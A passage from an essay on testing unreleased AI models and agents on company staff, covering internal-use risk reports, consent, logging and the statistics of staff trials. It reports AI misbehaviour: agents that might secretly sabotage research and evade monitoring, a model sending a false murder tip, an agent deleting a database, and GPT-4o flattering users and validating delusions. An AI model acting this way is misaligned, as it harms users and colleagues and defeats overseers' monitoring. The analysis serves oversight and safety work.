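Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report on internal use that would satisfy California's SB 53, a very similar law in New York and the European Union's code of practice. The company would set out a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough to use. It would have to cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them.

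For each danger, the report would cover means, motive and opportunity. With an agent that might sabotage research, the company would ask whether the agent is able to do so secretly, whether tests suggest it would try, and whether its permissions and the monitoring would let it succeed. If a change seriously undermined the safety case, the company would have 14 days to write a new one. Otherwise it would update regulators every three months. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

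Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low, but not entirely negligible, risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. For a later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its technical employees read passages it had removed from the public version and asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. This access helps engineers give informed consent, but it doesn't extend to a recruiter whose files the agent can open unless Anthropic also counts recruiters as technical employees.

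The reports that Delaney and colleagues propose would include little about people who never agreed to be exposed to the models. The reports would leave out ordinary failures, such as code that doesn't work because the task was too hard, although a coworker may lose a week to one. Delaney and colleagues want companies to list even minor misbehaviour during internal use, which could include a false tip or an unwanted form, but they don't ask companies to report who was affected or whether those people knew.

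They also want companies to show that internal use adds little risk compared with AI systems that are already public. This comparison makes sense for a weapon recipe that anyone could get from a public chatbot, but it makes less sense for accidents. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent was no less of a burden because a customer's agent might also have sent one.

Charnock and colleagues come closer to what staff need by proposing that companies disclose who can use an internal model, which uses are forbidden, how long the model works without supervision, and how staff can report problems. They also count a public model as internally deployed if the company uses it for sensitive work such as research, evaluations or making training data. This definition could cover Haiku 4.5, which might fall outside a report limited to models riskier than those on sale.

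Companies have good reason to keep some details private, since a published description of their monitoring could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and showing the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders. Outside access can be very useful. When David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, he found several previously unknown weaknesses.

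A company could add a short table to any of these reports, listing the groups its agents can affect, whether each group knows this, and how many outsiders the company has had to notify since the last report. The table would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor.

### Can an engineer refuse?

An engineer who worries about an unreleased agent may not be free to avoid it. A company can order staff to use the agent, remove the old tool, or set deadlines that nobody could meet without the new one. Measuring how much each person uses AI may have the same effect, even if the company calls that use optional.

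Heavy use of coding agents is already normal among OpenAI's researchers. The company's published figures don't show that it punishes anyone for using them less, or that managers see each person's usage. But a researcher who never used the agents would stand out to anyone who can see those numbers, and might well worry about their next review.

xAI's tutors eventually received a direct order to supply their faces and voices. An order to use a new tool is easier to justify, because employers choose their workers' tools all the time, and an engineer has no general right to keep a favourite text editor. An order to use AI can therefore be legitimate. But the company then has to defend the agent as it would defend any other workplace equipment, by showing that it's safe enough for people who would rather not use it. It can't also rely on their consent.

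A better policy is to require AI but not the unreleased version. Engineers could still work quickly with the company's latest public model. They might lose some speed, but very few tasks need an unreleased model. Any measure of AI use should count the two versions equally, and managers shouldn't see which one a person uses.

The risk reports could make this harder by encouraging companies to measure more. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing spending on models with researchers' salaries, and surveying staff about how much faster they work with them. Regulators have good reason to want this information because it may be an early sign that research is becoming automated. They need only a total for the whole company, though, and a table ranking teams would put pressure on any engineer who lowers her team's score.

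Refusing to use an unreleased model or agent is especially risky for people on work visas. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 the US government approved 219 people to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas for specialised foreign workers. The government has also proposed ending the 60-day period in which these workers may stay in the US after losing a job. Without it, an engineer who lost her job after a dispute about a coding agent might have to leave almost immediately.

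Even staff who successfully refuse to use an unreleased model or agent are only partly protected. An engineer who keeps the old tool still works with code that other people's agents have written, on servers that those agents can use.

### What logging costs staff

To protect colleagues and outsiders from an agent, a company has to record what the agent does. An employer can use the same records to see which tasks confuse its employees and what they asked the agent late at night.

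Software can also search far more records than any manager could read. When Anthropic widened its search for security incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out. The transcripts included tests, training and the work of subsidiary agents, so they were not just conversations with staff. But the method would work on staff conversations too. If a company picked out the same share, about 2%, of the sessions of an engineer who had 20 a day, software would review about two of her sessions a week.

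Some of this monitoring is aimed at employees. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how they vet, log and restrict staff who might steal or misuse a model. One dishonest employee could do a great deal of harm with a powerful model, so these measures are reasonable. But an engineer who accepted logging to catch a faulty agent may not have realised that it is also meant to detect theft or misuse by her. The company should tell her both purposes before she starts.

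The company should also forbid in writing any other use of the logs. A manager who can search them for an engineer's name before a pay review will eventually be tempted to do it. The company should keep the logs away from managers and record every search so that someone independent can check who looked.

In most cases, reviewers need to check only the agent's actions, such as the commands it ran, the files it changed and the websites it contacted. They would open the conversation only if an action looked wrong. If an engineer had pasted in a doctor's letter to explain why she needs an extension, reviewers could find out that the agent deleted a database without reading the letter.

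Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy but could hide harm to outsiders. If Anthropic had destroyed all its records after 90 days, it might never have found the January incident that came to light in August. A company could therefore keep the list of an agent's actions for a year or two but delete ordinary conversations after a month, unless an investigation needs them. It would sometimes lose useful evidence about why an agent did something, but that seems acceptable if it avoids keeping years of its employees' private remarks.

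Staff also need somewhere to talk that isn't logged. An engineer who wants help writing a complaint about the agent or her manager shouldn't have to ask the agent. She needs a person outside her chain of command for that. She could use a personal account with a public chatbot for some private questions, as long as she doesn't put company secrets into it.

### A check for one coding agent

Suppose a company wants to give an unreleased coding agent to 60 volunteer engineers. The agent will change code that 400 engineers share, run jobs on shared servers, read and send messages through the volunteers' accounts, and browse the web. The project lead has all 60 consent forms and wants to start on Monday.

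| Who the agent can affect | Have they agreed? | What to remove or limit | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 volunteers | Yes, if they could refuse | Access to private messages and personal files | Known faults, what the logs contain and how to switch back |
| The other 340 engineers | No | Changing shared code without human review; stopping other people's jobs | When the agent starts, which changes it made and how to report damage |
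| Colleagues who write to the volunteers | No | Reading shared channels or sending messages | Whether the agent can see anything they write |
| Owners of websites | No, and they don't know | Submitting forms, creating accounts and posting | What happened, as soon as the company finds an incident |
| People the agent might describe to others | No, and they don't know | The same actions on websites; sending messages outside the company | What it said about them, if it could have hurt them |

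The 60 forms cover only the first row. For the 340 other engineers, the company can announce the agent, invite objections, and let them mark code and jobs that the agent must not touch. This gives them some control over the things they care about most, though it isn't the same as consent, because someone who objects to the whole idea will still have to work alongside the agent. Human review and separate permissions for each job should prevent most of the remaining damage.

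The messages are easier to deal with, because a coding agent rarely needs to read everything an engineer receives. The company should remove that access and let volunteers paste in a message when it's relevant, leaving out anything personal. The sender may still not like this, but people already forward work messages to one another.

The company can't ask every website owner to agree, so it has to remove any agent permissions that could harm those owners. Engineers mostly need an agent to read technical documentation, and the company can store copies of much of it or approve a list of sites. If a task requires filling in a form, the engineer can use a copy of the site or ask the owner first. Otherwise, engineers should submit the form themselves.

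Human approval is useful for a few actions, such as sending an email outside the company. Kok Tin Gan, a cybersecurity executive quoted by PBS, stresses that someone must decide what authority an agent has and which actions require approval. But an engineer who has to approve 80 harmless commands a day will soon stop reading them. It's better to forbid the most dangerous actions completely and ask for approval only where the engineer might say no.

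The project lead may complain that these limits will make the agent much less useful, and this is partly true. The agent may leave a server busy all night because it can't stop other people's jobs, or miss the answer to a problem because it can't browse freely. But the engineers would get most of the benefit of those permissions, while other people would bear most of the risk. The company can restore a permission later if there's evidence that the agent uses it safely, and if the people it could affect have some protection.

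Before Monday, the lead should also decide whom to tell about an incident. The person on duty needs to know at once so that they can stop the agent. That person should tell the volunteer whose request started it, without blame, and affected colleagues should hear the same day. If the agent has reached an outsider, the company should contact them within two working days of finding out, even if it can't yet explain the cause. It should tell them what the agent did and when, what information it took or sent, and whom to call.

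Companies also have to report some incidents to the government. SB 53 sets deadlines for the most serious ones, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration responded to Anthropic's disclosures by requiring AI companies to report incidents. A company that reports to the White House should still call the owner of an affected website, however small, because the owner may need to check their own system.

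Daily use has no natural end, so the company should set one. Everyone's access could expire after eight weeks unless someone outside the project renews it. That person should review the incidents, the permissions and how many volunteers have gone back to the old tool. They should also talk to some of the 340 engineers who never volunteered, because the 60 who did may like the agent too much to notice the trouble it causes everyone else.

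## What staff exposure can and cannot show

People who enjoy a new tool can be poor judges of its dangers. Google learned this in the autumn of 2012, when it lent some employees a Lexus that could drive itself on a freeway. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), by the project that later became Waymo, explains that none of the volunteers worked on the car. They drove to the freeway, merged manually, settled into one lane and switched on the software. They had promised in writing to watch the road the whole time and knew they would be on camera.

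The employees loved the system. They all said their commute had become less stressful and tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner when she got home. But they stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Business Insider reported that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, dated the project to 2013 and said another employee had fallen asleep at about 55 mph.

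A driver who has stopped paying attention can't take over quickly. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about 500 metres. Google gave up on a car that needed a watchful driver and set out to build a fully driverless one.

Staff exposure worked very well in Google's small trial. One sleeping driver was enough to show that the design had a serious problem, so Google didn't need to know what share of drivers would fall asleep. The volunteers' expertise hardly mattered either, because almost anyone may relax once a machine seems to be working well. Jacobsen's dinner party and the early incidents with Claude Mythos Preview were useful for the same reason, since one confirmed case proves that something can happen.

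The trial also worked because Google watched what people did. X, the Google laboratory where the car began, described the feedback as overwhelmingly positive, so a questionnaire alone would have supported putting the car on sale.

### What zero cases can rule out

Companies are usually more interested in a trial in which nothing bad happened than in one that revealed harm. How much such a trial proves depends mainly on how many people took part.

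Suppose a model harms each user with probability *p*. One person escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* people in a trial escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the luckier the company would have to be to see no harm. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is therefore the one that satisfies

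(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hadn't yet had a disaster with a particular operation. It works well for groups of more than about 30 people. For smaller groups, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the 20 people who had apparently inhaled hexamethonium safely before the Hopkins study, the limit would have been about 14%, even if the reports on them had been complete.

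OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table applies the rule to staff trials of different sizes and shows the chance of seeing no case if each participant had a 0.07% risk.

| Staff in the trial | Highest rate that zero cases can't rule out | Cases this would allow among a billion users | Chance of seeing no case if the true rate is 0.07% |
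|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450 million | Over 99% |
| 30 | 10% | 100 million | 98% |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | 81% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 12% |

A company with 300 staff would probably see no cases, and one with 3,000 would still miss the problem about one time in eight. A company would need about 4,300 staff to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The limits in the table are not estimates of harm, and the true rate could be zero. But a company that reports no problems among its 3,000 employees has not ruled out a million cases among a billion users.

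OpenAI's figure is uncertain because its detection system produces false alarms, and the company warned that the estimate might change substantially. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because some people become psychotic or manic without using a chatbot. So if two employees in a trial of 3,000 fell ill, the company couldn't tell from that alone whether the model caused their illness.

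The calculation also assumes that the company notices every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* examined 37 studies of such programmes for young people, three of which implied there was no harm without explaining how anyone had checked. If a company misses half the cases among its 3,000 staff, its chance of seeing none rises from 12% to 35%.

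A company can also make its sample look larger by counting conversations instead of people. Ten employees might have 3,000 conversations with an assistant, but if the harm depends mostly on who is talking, the sample is effectively ten people. Counting sessions makes more sense for a coding agent that occasionally deletes files, because that fault depends more on the task than on the engineer. Even then, 3,000 sessions on one codebase are weak evidence of how the agent will behave on others.

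### Who is missing from the trial

The rule requires a random sample of future users, which staff never are. They were all selected through interviews, and they are well enough to hold a demanding job. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect, and it makes employees look healthier than the general population in many studies.

The same calculation works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages and genders. If a trial of 300 staff includes 12 people over 60 and finds no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm for that age group is 22%. The trial can't rule out any rate of harm for 14-year-olds, because none work at the company.

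Some of the people missing from staff trials are those most at risk. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork and later began talking to the chatbot about suicide. Mental health professionals told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. A company's staff probably include some people prone to such thinking, but the company doesn't know who they are and should not ask.

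Still, having a good job doesn't make anyone immune. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and persuaded a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had found a formula that could break the internet. AI companies also employ accountants and recruiters, and could easily include them in a staff trial rather than limiting it to safety researchers.

Expertise protects people from some harms. An engineer who has trained models to please users may recognise flattery that a lonely accountant would take as insight. But belief in the product can make staff overlook faults or blame their own prompts. Both effects could make a model look safer than it is, and a company can't correct for them just by testing the model on more staff.

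Letting people choose whether to take part also distorts the results. In August 2025, METR began an experiment comparing programming tasks done with and without AI. METR (2026) found that many developers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that it was probably underestimating how much AI helped, because it was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

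A staff trial could also mislead in the opposite direction. People who volunteer to test an unreleased assistant probably like assistants already, while colleagues who find them creepy stay away. Staff deserve to be recruited privately, and that is worth accepting this bias, but the company should describe its results as coming from willing users.

Testing on a selected group such as staff doesn't always hide harm. Engineers who use an agent for ten hours a day, with access to an entire codebase, may encounter faults that an ordinary customer wouldn't see in a year. Staff use can therefore be an unusually severe test of an agent, though it can be an unusually mild one for an AI companion.

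### Doctors who drew the wrong lesson

Medical self-experimenters have made some of these mistakes too. *The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) collects cases from 1767 to 2022 in which doctors deliberately exposed themselves to infectious material. Many of the doctors learned something true, but several of the best-known experiments supported false conclusions.

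In 1767 the surgeon John Hunter put pus from a patient with gonorrhoea into scratches on a penis, probably his own. A sore typical of syphilis developed. The patient probably had both diseases, and Hunter confused the two. Thirty years later Benjamin Bell introduced matter from a syphilitic sore into his own urethra and caught syphilis but not gonorrhoea.

Hunter wrongly assumed that he had exposed himself to only one thing. Staff trials often involve more than one exposure too, because companies tend to hand out new models just before a launch. If an engineer sleeps badly in the first week, the cause could be the assistant, the deadline or both. A comparison group working to the same deadline without the assistant would help to separate the two effects.

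Max von Pettenkofer, a German doctor, didn't believe that the cholera bacterium alone could cause serious disease. In 1892 he swallowed a broth full of it and became only mildly ill, which seemed to support his view. Rudolf Emmerich swallowed the bacteria the same year and became sicker than the patient who had supplied them, while Elie Metchnikoff, who also swallowed them, in France, had no symptoms. The three men could have reached different conclusions about cholera if each had relied only on his own reaction. An executive who is confident that a model is safe, and finds it harmless when using it, could be misled in the same way as Pettenkofer.

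More volunteers would not have corrected the French doctor Nicolas Chervin's mistake about yellow fever. In 1816 he drank large amounts of black vomit from a yellow fever patient and stayed well. He became a leading opponent of the theory that the disease was contagious, and after his report the French Academy had quarantine laws stopped in 1828. The doctor stayed well in every yellow fever experiment on Brabin and Brabin's list that has a reported outcome. But mosquitoes spread yellow fever, as the Havana experiments later confirmed, so 3,000 doctors could have drunk the vomit without falling ill. Chervin was right that the vomit was harmless, but his experiment couldn't show that it was safe to let an infected ship into port.

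This may be the most important of the historical cases for an AI company. Suppose a chatbot harms people mainly when they are alone at night and talk to it for hours about their troubles. Employees who ask it to summarise meetings in the morning are not exposed to that danger, however many of them there are. Before relying on the number of staff who took part, the company should write down how it thinks the harm would happen and check that somebody in the trial used the model that way. If it would be wrong to ask staff to do so, the trial can't test for that harm.

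### Sixteen developers and a clock

Staff may also misjudge effects they have experienced directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks in projects they knew well, 246 in all, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

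The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The programmers recorded the time for each task themselves, but they couldn't judge how long it would have taken otherwise. Staff face the same difficulty when a company asks whether an assistant has changed their opinions or mood, because they would have to know what those would have been if they had never used it.

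The measured slowdown is out of date. It was measured with early-2025 tools on large projects with strict standards, and the plausible range was 2% to 39%. In METR's follow-up, ten of the original programmers took about 18% less time with AI, although the range still included a small slowdown. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The gap between the programmers' self-reports and their measured results is more relevant here than the slowdown, but it also comes from those 16 people. METR knows of no other study that compares the two for the same people.

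There are other signs that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment. Employees' general beliefs about AI can therefore affect their answers, and employees of an AI company are likely to be more enthusiastic about it.

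AI companies publish polls of their own staff. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported surveys of fewer than 20 people each, and the one for Mythos included a poll of 130 people on Slack. In a late 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% boost in productivity, according to O'Reilly. These polls are useful for learning how staff feel about a model, but they are weak evidence of how much faster the company works and even weaker evidence that the model does no harm.

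A user also can't report problems that fall on someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code and the numbers of bugs and incidents all grew several times faster. A company that asks only the author of the code will hear about the gains, so it should ask the reviewer too.

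### Harms that take longer than the trial

In the Google trial, an hour behind the wheel would probably have shown very little, because people looked away only after they had seen the car work and come to trust it. Many harms of AI may develop the same way, as a person checks less of an agent's work each week or gradually brings more of their troubles to an assistant.

Drug companies face this problem too. ICH, which sets international standards for testing medicines, expects about 1,500 people to have taken a new drug for long-term use before it is approved. As part of the safety evidence, it accepts 100 patients followed for at least a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the company can be reasonably sure that the yearly rate is no more than 3%, by the same 3/*n* rule. A company can't replace those patients with 5,200 people who each take the drug for a week, even though the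 total exposure is the same, because they would stop before a reaction that takes six months could appear.

Any AI company would find it hard to follow 100 employees for a year on one version of a model. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. A harm that takes six months to appear would show up two versions later, when nobody could be sure which version had caused it. The company might still notice that something was wrong if it asked the same employees the same questions every few months.

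OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used the chatbot more. Either way, a staff trial with a limit of half an hour a day would rightly leave out the heaviest users.

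### How OpenAI released a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though its testers had noticed a problem that its measurements had missed. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to a small share of users and comparing those users with people using the old version. Users preferred a version known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

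OpenAI had partly trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that these ratings, combined with other changes that each looked helpful alone, had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. The A/B test couldn't expose this problem because, like the ratings, it measured whether people liked the answers.

Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH its vibe check. One member told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. Its replies did too much to keep conversations going, and they praised users extravagantly.

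Accounts differ on how clearly the team described the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without raising it formally. Overruling the team is harder to excuse if it had identified the problem than if it had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

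OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and happy users. It began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users began complaining almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying examples. ChatGPT told one user, who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

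On Sunday night, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI returned to GG anyway because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Nobody has published what the testers thought of GG before its release. But people who compare each version with the last are good at noticing sudden changes, and may miss a fault that both versions share or one that grows a little with every update.

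The testers also couldn't have said how many people HH would harm, or how badly. A company needs a separate measurement for that, and OpenAI took months to build one. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI launched an August version of GPT-5 before it had built its test for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. When it later ran the test on that version, 27% of the replies were acceptable, compared with 93% for an October update. The test deliberately used hard cases, so most real conversations would have gone better.

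### Should testers have a veto?

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its "vibe checks". OpenAI largely agreed and promised to treat problems with model behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

There is a case for going further and giving the testers a veto. They were right about HH, they know the product well, and the people who overruled them were under pressure to increase use. A veto would also prevent the company from hearing the testers' objections and proceeding anyway.

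But HH is famous because the testers were right. An update that made a few testers uneasy but turned out to be fine would rarely get a post-mortem. If, for example, one update in ten is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones, they would object to 8 harmful and 18 harmless updates out of every 100. Giving them a final veto would block more than twice as many harmless updates as harmful ones, and some of the harmless ones might fix dangerous faults. Experienced testers may also dislike a change just because they preferred the old model's style.

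A veto would also put pressure on testers. A designer who blocks a launch the whole company has been waiting for may find it harder to speak up next time. Testers of a persuasive model shouldn't have even a vote on its release.

A power to delay would avoid most of these problems. Any tester could privately ask someone independent of the launch to hold a release for five working days. The company would use that time to turn the tester's feeling into a question it could test. For HH, this could have been quick, because Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 and researchers had published others. Someone who hadn't used the model would then decide whether to release it, and would have to give the testers written reasons for going ahead. With the invented figures above, testers would hold about a quarter of updates. At GPT-4o's pace of five updates a year, that is roughly one hold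 a year, which a company can accept.

A tester charmed by a persuasive model can't do much damage with this power, since the worst they can do is fail to use it. But because a charmed tester may say nothing, the company should never treat the testers' silence as approval. In the example, the testers would still miss two of the ten harmful updates.

A company could also promise all this and quietly ignore it. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. It also asked who had approved the April update, which OpenAI did not disclose in its accounts of the update. A company that wants credit for listening to its testers should publish how often they asked for a delay and how often it released the model anyway.

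### What a company can claim

A company might have 300 volunteers from across its staff use a new assistant and coding agent for two months. It logs what the agent does and asks everyone about their health each week, but has no comparison group. Suppose it finds no serious harm to anyone's health. An honest announcement would give the number of people, the length of the trial and how the company looked for harm, and would add that the rate of serious harm among similar people could still be as high as 1%. The table sorts other claims the company might want to make.

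| Claim | What the staff data can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can delete a colleague's work | Support it, if it happened | One confirmed case is enough |
| Some users stop checking the agent's work | Support it, if the logs show this | The company recorded what people did |
| Serious short-term harm affects no more than about 1% of people like these volunteers | Support it, if the weekly questions would have caught the harm | Zero cases in 300 |
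| The new version flatters users more than the last one | Suggest it | Testers notice sudden changes, but a proper test should confirm them |
| The agent makes engineers faster | Suggest it | People misjudge this, so the company needs to assign tasks at random |
| The assistant caused an employee's insomnia | Suggest it | People also sleep badly for other reasons |
| Fewer than one user in 10,000 will suffer serious harm | Not touch it | This would take about 30,000 people who resemble the users |
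| The assistant is safe for teenagers | Not touch it | No teenagers took part |
| The assistant is safe to confide in every night for a year | Not touch it | The trial lasted two months, and few volunteers used it that way |
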